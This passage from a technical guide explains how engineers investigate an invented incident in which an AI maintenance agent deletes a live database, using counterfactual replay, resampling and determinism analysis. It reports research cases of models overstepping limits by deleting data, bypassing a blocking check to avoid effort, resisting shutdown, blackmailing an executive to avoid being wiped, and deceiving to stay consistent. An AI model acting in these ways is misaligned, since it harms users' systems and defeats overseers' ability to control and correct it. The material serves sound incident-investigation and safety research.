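With a disclosure rate of 70%, the estimate falls to 23%. The note's absence from the written reasoning nearly rules out its influence only if the model almost always discloses such influences. Disclosure might be that reliable if the agent had needed to work out in writing, from a series of dates and codes, that the note listed the database as retired. It is much less likely to be that reliable for a note that contained the word "retired". The engineers don't know their agent's disclosure rate, so they should try several values and see whether their conclusion changes.

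The model's failure to mention the other candidate causes is even weaker evidence that they played no part. A model has no particular reason to write about a confirmation rule that isn't in its prompt, or about the rewards it received in training. The credential's broad permissions made the deletion possible whether or not the model considered how broad they were.

Finally, the reasoning might contradict the action. For example, the log might show "Customers may still be using this database, so I should check before deleting it," followed immediately by the delete command. This seems to be rare. In the experiments in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, models that explicitly reasoned towards following the source almost always followed it. The engineers should therefore first suspect that the record is wrong or incomplete. The scaffolding may have changed the command, or the log may be missing a later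 passage in which the model reached a different conclusion.

If the record is complete, the engineers should not attribute the deletion to the model's stated intention to check, because the model didn't act on it. The command could have come from an unlikely random draw or from something the text doesn't show. Evidence from inside the model, which a later section covers, can sometimes contradict the written reasoning. But what the model wrote still helps to classify the error. It wrote that the database might be in use and deleted it anyway, which suggests a failure of decision-making rather than of understanding.

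## Counterfactual replay: changing one factor and running again

To test whether the note led the agent to delete the database, the engineers can use counterfactual replay, which means running the agent again from a recorded point with one factor changed and checking whether the outcome changes. The outcome can vary between runs even when nothing is changed, so one rerun proves little either way and the engineers need many.

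### The procedure

For the invented case, the engineers would go through these steps:

1. Restore the context exactly as it stood at a recorded step, with the same model version, tools and sampling settings.
2. Run the agent from there many times without changing anything, and count the deletions. This gives the base rate.
3. Write down the rival explanations and what each one predicts.
4. For each explanation, change one factor and leave everything else alone.
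5. Run each changed version many times and compare its rate with the base rate.

The base rate tests the reconstruction itself. If the unchanged context produces no deletions in 100 runs, either something is missing from it or the deletion was a rare event, which the next section covers. The engineers write down their predictions before the runs so they can't later adjust an explanation to fit the results.

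| Explanation | Change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The note misled the agent | Replace the note | Fewer deletions |
| The system prompt lacked a rule | Add a line requiring confirmation | Fewer deletions without confirmation |
| The credential was too broad | Use a key for the test server only | The agent still sends the command, but it fails |
| The model was disposed to press on | Use a different model | Fewer deletions |

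The last test is the weakest. Training makes two models differ in many ways at once, so a lower rate would show that not every model behaves this way, but not which part of the training was responsible.

Even with the note, the engineers have to choose what to change. They can replace it with a corrected note that lists the database as in use, which tests what would have happened if somebody had kept the records up to date, or remove it, which tests what would have happened if nobody had written it. The agent might almost never delete the database when given the corrected note, but still delete it often when there is no note. Removing the note also means that the search returns nothing, which might itself prompt the agent to look further. In the figures below, "without the note" therefore means that the search returned a note of similar length about something else.

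The engineers also have to restart the run early enough. By step 9, the model has already written that the database is retired, so removing the note then leaves the conclusion in the context. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measured how much influence can survive this way. They gave a small reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, and chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied its first sentence, its first two sentences and so on into a prompt without the hint, and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times from each point.

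The more sentences the researchers copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The hint had biased many small steps. For example, the word "Wait", which often marks a model's return to an earlier step, appeared 30% less often with a hint.

### When the run leaves the recorded path

As long as the agent makes the same tool calls as in the original run, the scaffolding can return the stored results. But in one replay the agent may check when the customer database was last used. It never checked that in the original run, so the log has no result for that call.

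The engineers could run the query on a copy of the database from just before the deletion. That gives a true answer, but only if the company kept such a copy, and it doesn't help with outside services whose state nobody saved.

The engineers could also have a language model write a plausible result, but then the simulated result may determine the outcome. If it is "no connections in 90 days", the agent will probably delete the database, and if it is "last connection two minutes ago", it probably won't. The engineers know that customers were still using the database, so here they can specify the answer themselves. For facts that nobody recorded, they should try several answers and report how much the deletion rate depends on them.

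Or they could stop the run at the unrecorded call and count it as "checked first". This avoids inventing anything, but an agent can still delete the database after checking.

Whichever they choose, the replay must have no connection to live systems, since the agent will often try to delete the database again.

The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter, describes an OpenAI result in which recorded conversations could often replace simulated environments for testing agents. This is encouraging for estimating how a model usually behaves, but it helps less with replaying a single run. Once the replay departs from the record, the record may lack a fact that matters to the outcome.

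### What 200 runs show about the note

Suppose the deletion rates of 80% with the note and 40% without it come from 100 runs in each condition. The difference is 40 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how far chance could move the result, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 100) ≈ 0.063

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 28 to 52 points. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the whole difference. With only ten runs in each condition and the same rates, the interval would run from about 1 to 79 points. The engineers need four times as many runs to halve the width of an interval.

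The interval accounts only for random variation between runs. If the restored context lacks a document that the agent had read, more runs will give a more precise estimate for the wrong situation. The 40 points are an average effect across runs, which is different from the probability that the note was necessary in the original run (50% to 75%).

The 40 deletions without the note also need explaining, so the engineers add a confirmation rule to the system prompt and run both versions again. They count only deletions the agent makes without asking.

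| Deletions in 100 runs | With the note | Without the note | Effect of the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confirmation rule | 80 | 40 | 40 points |
| Confirmation rule | 10 | 5 | 5 points |
| Effect of the rule | 70 points | 35 points | |

The note has much less effect once the rule is in place, which statisticians call an interaction. Here the interaction is 40 − 5 = 35 points, with a 95% interval of about 21 to 49.

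Because the two factors interact, the engineers can't divide the harm neatly between them. Making both changes cut the deletions from 80 to 5, a drop of 75. If the engineers remove the note first, removing it accounts for 40 of that drop and adding the rule accounts for 35. If they add the rule first, adding it accounts for 70 and removing the note accounts for 5. They could average the results from the two orders, but that would be a convention for sharing out blame, and nothing in the agent's behaviour makes it more correct than any other convention.

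The interaction also disappears if the engineers compare ratios, because the note doubles the number of deletions in both rows. A court that relies on relative risk would therefore see the same effect with and without the rule. An engineer deciding what to fix should compare points instead, because they show how many deletions each repair would prevent.

### Confusion or misalignment

A deletion might also be a sign of something wrong with the model. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper, is about how to tell whether a worrying action comes from misalignment or from a benign cause such as confusion. In this work, an action counts as misaligned if the model recognised that it went against what people wanted and took it anyway, and as a mistake if the model did harm without recognising it. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson call such investigations model forensics and stress that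 the two causes need very different fixes. A confirmation step may be enough for a confused agent, but an agent deliberately evading its overseers may look for a way around it.

In *Model Incrimination*, the researchers read the chain of thought to form hypotheses, since even unfaithful reasoning can suggest what drove an action. They then test the hypotheses by changing the prompt or the environment. They practised on six environments in which models do worrying things. Nobody knows the true cause in these cases, so the researchers rely on independent experiments that support the same explanation.

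In one environment, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a code library and then commit a small file. The library already had many errors that the check detects, so the check blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, the model used a workaround that broke its instructions instead of fixing the errors, and its reasoning often mentioned how much work the fixes would take.

Fewer errors led to fewer workarounds, as expected if the model was avoiding effort. If it had instead misunderstood the task and thought the errors were outside it, it should sometimes have advised that they were when the researchers presented the situation in the third person, but it never did. The paper concludes that the model has a real disposition towards less effortful actions.

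It was harder to establish whether the model recognised that its user would object. To test this, the researchers let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would check. It did not choose the narrower review more often after a workaround, as it should have if it were trying to hide the workaround. The researchers have limited confidence in this result because the model may have noticed the test or misunderstood the choice. It may also have been willing to take a shortcut but not to cover it up.

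In Aditya and Gerson's most detailed case, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client, a government agency in Myanmar, used the product to monitor ethnic minorities. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to the email, which Aditya and Gerson call whistleblowing. When they replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, the rate fell to zero.

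They then removed possible reasons one at a time. Removing the ethically troubling content lowered the rate to 35%, while removing either legal concerns or the risk to investors lowered it by only about 10 points. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several reasons together. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself but a noticeable one once other reasons were gone, so an investigator who tested each factor separately would have ruled the country out.

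The model warned the company's board in 88% of runs, a reporter in 29%, a regulator in 23% and landlords in 11%. If only ethics had mattered, it should have warned a regulator or a reporter at least as readily as anyone else, so Aditya and Gerson infer that the recipient's financial stake also mattered. In its justifications, the model endorsed many motives at once. The ethical motive wasn't the one it endorsed most often, although removing that motive had the largest effect.

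In another case, the researchers wrote DeepSeek R1's earlier behaviour into the context, then traced its deception to a tendency to stay consistent with that behaviour. An agent's first misstep in a run can therefore help cause the next. The other models they studied did not show this tendency.

Aditya and Gerson conclude that they can sometimes find a simple decisive factor when one exists, but that more complex cases are much harder and it is often unclear what an edit has really changed. In the invented case, the engineers could add a line to the context showing that a customer had used the database a minute earlier. If the agent still deleted the database about as often, a mistaken belief that it was retired would be a poor explanation.

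### The shutdown-resistance study

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported a case in which further tests changed how an action was interpreted. Models were working through maths problems when they received a message that their machine would shut down. Some disabled the shutdown mechanism, which looked like self-preservation.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) investigated Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same environment. The researchers concluded from the model's reasoning that it was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. They then stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, and the model stopped resisting.

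Palisade had also varied the instruction. In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, one version told the model to allow the shutdown even with the task unfinished. A stronger one added "YOU MUST", and the strongest gave this instruction priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often resisted. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Models differed widely, and they were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than in the user's message. The engineers in the invented case should therefore test their confirmation rule where they intend to put it.

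A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* objected to the word "ambiguity", arguing that the model may recognise that avoiding shutdown helps with many goals, but not strongly enough to override an explicit order. Someone replied that there was little evidence here of a general drive to survive, as distinct from avoiding a shutdown because it would interrupt the current task. Researchers on both sides agree that something like a drive to finish the task explains much of the behaviour.

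The objection is valid because an instruction that gives shutdown priority makes the prompt both clearer and more forceful, and either change could explain the result. Palisade's versions partly separate these explanations, because "YOU MUST" adds force without establishing which instruction comes first. The engineers' confirmation rule has the same problem. If there are fewer deletions after they add it, the earlier instructions may have left it unclear whether the agent should ask, or the rule may outweigh a tendency to continue without asking.

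### Resampling single sentences

Investigators can also use replay on the model's own reasoning, to see which sentence turned it towards the harmful action. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut a chain of thought just before a sentence, had the model continue from there 100 times, and compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence. They discarded new continuations that began with a sentence of similar meaning, since these tell little about what happens without it. The importance of sentence S is then

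importance(S) = Σ p′(a) ln [p′(a) / p(a)]

The sum runs over all answers a, p(a) is the probability of answer a with the sentence, and p′(a) is the probability with a different sentence in its place. This measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if the sentence makes no difference. Suppose the maintenance agent deletes the database in 90% of continuations that keep the sentence "The note lists this database as retired" and in 45% of those that replace it. The sentence's importance is 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.9) + 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.1), or about 0.63.

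One of their examples asks how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits at four bits each make 20 bits, overlooking that the leading 6 needs only three. Over the next few sentences, its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, declines. At sentence 13 it decides to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance rises sharply. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces an immediate answer, misses this turning point because the model hasn't yet done the calculation. Across 20 chains of thought on maths problems, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt mattered more than those that recalled facts or calculated.

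Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully handle conclusions the model could reach by several routes. If the engineers remove the sentence about the note, the model may write it again two lines later, and the original sentence will look unimportant.

Macar and colleagues address this by resampling repeatedly until the idea stays out of the rest of the text. The number of attempts this takes is the sentence's resilience. They then compare outcomes using only runs in which the idea never appears.

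They applied this to a well-known test scenario in which a model learns that an executive plans to wipe it and also finds evidence of his affair. Some models respond with blackmail, and their reasoning may include lines such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". In four models, such sentences usually disappeared for good after one to four attempts to remove them. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of roughly two to four percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome near 50%. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail were more important.

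Macar and colleagues suggest that the lines about survival were closer to rationalisations than to causes. They don't rule out self-preservation as a factor, because the text may not reflect everything inside the model. So an incriminating sentence in a chain of thought did not necessarily cause the harmful action.

Investigators can also make the reverse error of treating a sentence as a cause because it reliably precedes the outcome. In a separate experiment on job applications, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no causal effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

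That experiment also detected an influence that the models almost never mention. Changing only the applicant's name, and therefore the implied ethnicity and gender, changed how often certain sentences appeared in the reasoning. On average, these sentences accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black female and White male names, although the result was statistically significant for only five of eight résumés.

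The main drawback is cost. At 100 continuations per sentence, a chain of 144 sentences, the average in *Thought Anchors*, needs 14,400 continuations.

### Edits the model would not have written

Critics can object that the model would never encounter the edited context in practice. If the engineers insert "Wait, this may be a live database" into the model's reasoning, the model may treat the sentence as out of place and ignore it. The engineers would then wrongly conclude that doubt makes no difference to what the model does.

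In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and other reasons to hold back. Handwritten sentences, and sentences from other models or other contexts, changed the outcome very little on average. The researchers then had the model itself write many possible next sentences and kept those with the desired meaning. These had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the behaviour.

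This works for the model's reasoning but not for documents, which the model didn't write. To replace a document, the engineers can use a real note from the same company instead of writing one. They can also try several substitutes. If the deletion rate is about 40% with each of five notes, it probably doesn't depend on an oddity in one of them.

### Replaying the same random draws

Repeated runs give only an average effect. To learn more about the original run, investigators can change the context while keeping that run's random draws, and see what the model would have written.

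Gumbel-max sampling gives "the same luck" a precise meaning. For each token i, the software draws a random number g_i from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and then picks the token with the highest score:

score(i) = ln p(i) + g_i

This picks each token i with probability p(i), as ordinary sampling does. In the replay, the engineers keep every g_i and change only the probabilities.

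Suppose the invented run depended on one choice, whether the agent deleted the database, asked the employee about the note or checked recent use. With the note, the agent deletes the database with probability 0.8, asks with probability 0.2 and never checks. Without the note, it deletes the database with probability 0.4, checks with probability 0.6 and never asks.

| Option | Random number | Score with the note | Score without the note |
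|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.5 | −0.22 + 0.5 = **0.28** | −0.92 + 0.5 = −0.42 |
| Ask | 1.2 | −1.61 + 1.2 = −0.41 | Impossible |
| Check | 0.3 | Impossible | −0.51 + 0.3 = **−0.21** |

With these draws, the agent deletes the database when it has the note and chooses "check" when it doesn't, so the deletion depended on the note. If the random number for "check" had been −0.4, the agent would have deleted the database with or without the note.

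Few companies record these numbers. Without them, the engineers can still generate many sets of numbers and keep those that reproduce the recorded choice, if they have the model's token probabilities. In this example, about 55% of the sets that lead to deletion with the note do not lead to it without the note.

The objection is that this 55% depends on how the options are drawn. Another method divides a line from 0 to 1 into segments as long as the options' probabilities, then uses the same random number to pick a point on the line with and without the note. If the segments are ordered delete, ask, check, the note makes the difference in 50% of deletions. If the order is check, delete, ask, it does so in 75%. With fresh, independent draws, it does so in 60%. All these methods produce 80% deletions with the note and 40% without it, so no number of ordinary runs could show which method captures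 what would have happened.

Gumbel-max sampling has a sensible property that the line lacks. Suppose removing the note doubles the probability of the recorded token and increases another token's probability by 50%. Under Gumbel-max sampling, the replay never switches from the recorded token to that other one. On the line it can, because the segments have moved. This is a good reason to prefer Gumbel-max sampling, though using it is still an assumption.

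If the company's software used Gumbel-max sampling and stored its random numbers, the engineers could find out exactly what it would have written without the note. But another company running the same model with a different sampler could get a different answer, so the result is a weak basis for blaming the note. The comparison also becomes less meaningful as the run goes on, because after the first changed word, each later random number applies to a different text.

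### Tests the model may notice, and factors nobody varied

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Gerson and Aditya warn in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* that test environments can be contrived in many ways. Anthropic's researchers audit models in simulated deployments, which they say are never perfect replicas of real ones. They chose their main cases from runs in which the model didn't mention a test, but accept that this doesn't rule out subtler awareness.

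Aditya and Gerson found that, across runs of the funding email, the model behaved almost identically whether or not it mentioned that it might be in a test. They suggest that a model may notice that a setting is artificial without working out what the test measures, which would leave it no clear way to adapt. Their comparison covers only suspicions that the model wrote down.

One advantage of replaying a real incident is that, until engineers change something, the model has no more reason to suspect a test than it had originally. The starting context comes from actual use, and the model receives nothing else. Only an edit or a simulated tool result can add new clues that it is being tested. The engineers can count remarks about testing in the edited and unedited runs, and distrust an edit that makes such remarks more common.

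Factors that nobody thought to vary are harder to deal with, but behavior that remains unexplained can at least show that something is missing. In the funding email, a 35% whistleblowing rate without the ethical content showed that there were other reasons, and the fall to 3% suggested that the researchers had found most of them. The engineers can also search without a hypothesis by replacing half of the context with neutral material, checking whether the deletion rate changes, and then repeating this within the half that matters. This can miss factors that have an effect only in combination, such as the country in the funding email.

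Testing many changes produces false positives. If the engineers test 20 irrelevant changes independently at the usual 5% level, they have a 64% chance of seeing at least one apparent effect. The largest effect may stand out only because they tried so many changes, so *Decoy-Calibrated Failure Audits for Language Models* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding when an explanation is credible enough to report. A simple safeguard is to repeat the comparison that showed the largest effect with fresh runs and report only the second result. That requires continued access to the same model, which investigators don't always get, as the section on the Hugging Face incident shows.

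## Nondeterminism and lost systems: when the event cannot be repeated

Engineers who replay an incident may be trying to repeat the exact event, with the model writing the same words and sending the same command. Or they may be trying to reproduce how often such events occur, which can be possible even when no single run can be reproduced. The deletion rates of 80% and 40% in the invented case measure this frequency.

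The investigator can answer most questions without repeating the run exactly. The database server's records establish what happened, and the credential's permissions largely explain why nothing stopped it. To show a disposition, the engineers need rates from many runs. Exact repetition is most useful for finding out what in that run caused the deletion, because the engineers could keep the run's random draws and change only the note. A successful repetition would also be strong evidence that nobody had edited the record.

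### Why the same input gives different outputs

Random sampling is the most obvious source of variation. Software computes its random numbers from a starting value called the seed. The same seed always produces the same numbers, so a company that stores it can repeat the random draws. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so there are no draws to repeat.

Outputs still vary at temperature 0 because computers round. They store a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and the result of a sum can then depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits:

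(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000 + 4 = 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1000 + 8 = 1010

If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding two fours to 1000 one at a time gives 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 each time. Adding the fours together first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) has an extreme example in which eight numbers that should sum to zero gave 102 different totals, depending on the order in which they were added.

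Thinking Machines Lab found that unpredictable finishing times among the parallel parts of a graphics processor (GPU) are not the main reason the order changes, though many people had assumed they were. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was identical every time.

The order changes with the size of the batch, the group of customers' requests that a server processes together. When the batch is large, each part of the chip can compute a whole sum by itself, but when it is small, the software splits long sums among several parts to keep them all busy, and so adds the numbers in a different order. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also distinguishes this variation from variation that occurs when the batch is unchanged, which it describes as uncommon in current models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*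 reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs can also change a model's responses.

What the maintenance agent wrote at 14:32 may therefore have depended on how many other people were using the same server. The software company can't log that, and the model's provider could do so only by storing the make-up of the batch for every token.

Requests from other customers can have a larger effect on mixture-of-experts models. These contain many subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Some designs limit how many tokens an expert can take at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that the experts that process a token can then depend on the other requests in the batch. Results can differ by more than rounding because different experts process the token.

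Outside systems change too. A search index may have new documents, or a slow tool may time out in one run and return a result in the next. Even if a replay returns the same tool results, the agent may draw a different conclusion from them. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026), a study of a company's document-search system, found 185 cases in which two runs made directly contradictory factual claims although the retrieval trace showed no difference.

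### How one token changes the rest

Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on the model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

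Tiny rounding differences can change a model's output when two tokens are almost tied. Suppose the maintenance agent has written "The note lists this database as retired, so" and the tokens "it" and "I" have nearly equal scores. "It" leads to "it is safe to delete", and "I" leads to "I should check whether anyone still uses it". The rest of the text follows from whichever token is chosen, and the agent's next tool call may return different information.

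Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much coding agents vary when they repeat the same task. They tested three models, each with two kinds of scaffolding, on 500 programming tasks, and ran each task ten times at each of two temperatures, for 60,000 runs in total. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Even at temperature 0, one agent solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks, depending on the attempt. Another, at its usual temperature, solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five.

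Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the agent's behavior. One of the agents solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 but 20.4% at temperature 0. Engineers who lower the temperature to make their replays more consistent may therefore measure a deletion rate that differs from the live agent's.

### What it costs to make a model repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU. In a language model, normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention all add up long lists of numbers. The new kernels are batch-invariant, meaning they add each list in the same order whatever the batch size.

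Attention was the hardest to change. The software usually divides a list into as many equal parts as it needs to keep the chip busy, so the number of parts varies with the load. For example, it might divide 1,000 entries into four parts of 250. The new kernel always uses parts of 256 entries, with one shorter part for the remainder. With these changes, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

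The fix slowed the model. In a separate test with a smaller model, the standard software answered 1,000 requests in 26 seconds. The repeatable version took 55 seconds, then 42 with a better attention kernel.

Serving software now offers deterministic inference as an option. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) calls vLLM the most widely used open-source program for running language models. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, its version of the feature is still in beta, is off by default, and also works with random sampling if the request includes a seed. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar option in that program, also off by default. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% when the SGLang option launched.

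*LLM-42* (2026) reports that one customer's request for repeatable output can slow down everyone else. In its test, a single such request forced the whole batch through slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why providers mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification. Its method generates text at normal speed, checks it with a fixed calculation and goes back to where the two disagree. *CoRun* (2026) instead fills each batch to a fixed shape, so that the fast kernels mostly add numbers in the same order.

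Repeatable modes don't always work as intended. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, call a system deterministic if, with a fixed model and configuration, the same prompt and starting sampler state always give scores identical to the last bit. They varied the batch, how the server split the prompt, and its reuse of stored results. With Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary vLLM matched in 177 of 296 batch comparisons, and its repeatable mode matched in all 296. With Gemma 3 4B, which isn't on vLLM's list of tested models, all four repeatable configurations of vLLM and SGLang produced mismatches in every kind of test. A mismatch in the last bits often leaves the chosen token unchanged, but it may change the token when the top scores are nearly tied.

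One of their tests is directly relevant to counterfactual replay. In the original run, the model generates its reasoning token by token. When engineers restart from a later point, the server processes that reasoning as one block, which can involve different arithmetic. In one repeatable SGLang configuration, the two calculations gave identical scores in only 3 of 384 comparisons.

Qin and colleagues built a system, Vosti, and used mathematical proofs to check that its results don't depend on such differences. Vosti passed all 5,488 of their comparisons, but the guarantee doesn't cover other hardware, compilers or number formats.

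If the provider in the invented case used ordinary kernels during the original run, switching on a repeatable mode afterwards will make the engineers' replays match one another, but not necessarily the original. The engineers still need a different seed for each run to measure how often an outcome occurs, because repeatable runs with the same seed all produce the same result.

### Checking a record within a tolerance

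Investigators who can't reproduce a text exactly can still test whether a particular model probably wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues' method requires the original seed and a trusted copy of the model. Investigators feed in the recorded text and calculate which token their copy would have chosen at each position with the same random numbers. If the same model wrote the text, more than 98% of the tokens match.

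Where they differ, the method measures by how much. With the Gumbel-max sampling described in the previous section, which most current serving software uses, the gap at one position is the difference between two tokens' scores, random numbers included:

gap = (highest score) − (score of the recorded token)

In the earlier example, "delete" scored 0.28 and "ask" −0.41. If the log showed that the agent had asked, the gap would be 0.69. The investigators then compare the score gaps in the record with those from runs they know to be sound, including runs on other chips.

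A single token is rarely conclusive, so investigators need many. Karvonen and colleagues needed at most 300 tokens to reliably detect a model whose weights had been compressed to four bits, but 1,000 to 5,000 to detect some smaller changes. A long log can therefore show whether the provider ran the model and settings it claims, but not why the model wrote "delete".

The engineers can still use the same calculation to examine the decisive token. If "delete" scored above the next option by less than the usual rounding error, the server's load could have changed which token was chosen, and they shouldn't expect the event to repeat exactly. If the margin was wide, rounding at that position is a poor explanation for the choice.

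### When the harm is rare

So far the invented agent has deleted the database often. Suppose instead that the note said only that the database might be retired, and that the agent deletes it in 1 run out of 20,000. The chance of seeing at least one deletion in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)ⁿ

This reaches 95% at about 60,000 runs. If each run takes a minute, that is 1,000 hours of computing for one deletion.

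Suppose the engineers stop after 300 replays without a deletion. If the true rate were 1%, they would still have a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing none. They can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%, a bound 200 times the actual rate in this example.

Testing whether something caused the event takes far more runs than seeing the event once. If removing the note halved the rate from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 40,000, the engineers would need roughly 940,000 runs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

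Rare harms are easy to miss even when researchers look for them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when the researchers generated one answer per request at temperature 0, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when they randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request.

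They also found that a method called importance sampling could estimate such rates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They altered the model's internal values to make harmful outputs more likely, then weighted each output to correct for the change. If the altered model writes a certain output with probability 1 in 20 and the original does so with probability 1 in 20,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. The method requires access to the model's internals.

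Angell and colleagues also report that harmless rewording of a request can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. So when 300 replays produce no deletion, a small gap in the restored context may be the reason. Investigators can judge this partly by how many times the agent has run. If the company has run it only 50 times, the chance that a 1-in-20,000 event would have occurred is 0.25%, and a missing document is a more plausible explanation. This argument is much weaker if thousands of other companies use the same agent, because the event was likely to happen to one of them eventually.

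Engineers who have the weights can also compute the probability of every token in the recorded run without sampling. The probability of the whole run means little, because any long text has a tiny probability. But a single token with a probability of 1 in 5,000 would show where the run departed from what the model would usually produce.

### Restarting late in the run

Engineers can reproduce a rare event in fewer replays by restarting the agent shortly before it. Suppose that in 1 run out of 100 the agent concludes that the database is retired, and that it then deletes the database in 1 out of 200 of those runs. If the engineers restart just after the recorded conclusion, they need about 600 replays instead of 60,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion. They can then study why the agent sometimes goes ahead without checking.

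If investigators restart a run after the agent has reached an unusual conclusion, they still won't know why it reached it. The later they restart, the more often the replays will end in the same harm, but the less that rate explains. If they restart after the agent has written "I will now delete the database", nearly every replay will end in deletion, which shows only that the agent usually does what it has just announced.

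Multiplying the two rates to get the overall rate is also risky, because the engineers measured the 1 in 200 rate after only one wording of the conclusion, and other wordings may lead to deletion more or less often. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns more generally that finding a failure is different from estimating its probability.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid this problem by restarting from many partial outputs at once. At set points they copy the more promising outputs and drop some of the common ones, adjusting each output's weight so that the total probability stays the same. On average, the estimate equals the true rate. The reduction in samples can be modest, though. In their main comparison, on a small story-writing model, the best version needed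 about half as many samples as direct sampling, and two poorly guided versions needed more.

### When the system is gone or out of reach

All these methods assume that the investigators can still run the same system. But a provider can change a model without changing its name, and a customer who repeats the request may not know that they are using a different model.

The software around the weights also changes. Luu reports that vLLM's developers merged 1,918 code changes in June 2026, about 64 a day. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and kept the most probable tokens from being chosen, causing errors such as Thai characters in answers to English prompts. If that bug had caused an incident, replays after the repair would not have reproduced the fault, and investigators could easily have attributed the harm to random sampling.

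A company can prepare for silent updates by running a fixed set of prompts every week and keeping the outputs. After an incident, it runs the prompts again and compares the new outputs with the saved ones, using a statistical test that needs only the outputs. A clear difference shows that something has changed. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because an update could affect how the agent handles retired databases without affecting anything the prompts cover.

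When a provider retires a model, engineers may be tempted to test its successor instead. That can show whether the note would mislead another model, but it can't give the deletion rate of the old one. Providers could avoid this loss by keeping the weights. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, although investigators would also need the old serving software and suitable chips. (The section on the Hugging Face incident covers an investigation in which OpenAI had deactivated the model.)

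Suppose the provider adds a system prompt that the software company can't see, including an instruction to finish tasks without asking. As long as the prompt stays the same, the engineers can still measure the effect of the note, because the prompt is present both with and without the note. But they can't tell whether the agent's haste comes from training or from the prompt.

Engineers who can reach the model only through its interface are similarly limited. They can change the documents and count deletions, but usually can't check the arithmetic, alter the model's internal values or control what else is in the batch.

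| What remains | What investigators can still conclude | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Full record, seed, weights, and the original software and chips in repeatable mode | What the model would have written in that run with a different note | Whether another sampling method would give the same answer |
| Full record and weights, but no seed | Deletion rates with and without the note, and how likely each recorded token was | Whether the note was necessary in that run |
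| Full record and the same model through an interface | The same rates, if deletions are common enough to count | The effect of hidden instructions, and the rate of rare harms |
| Full record and a successor model | Whether the note can mislead a different model | How often the original model would have deleted the database |
| Full record and no model | What the agent read, wrote and did, and in what order | How much the note changed the risk |
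| The database server's log only | When the deletion happened and under which credential | What led to the command |

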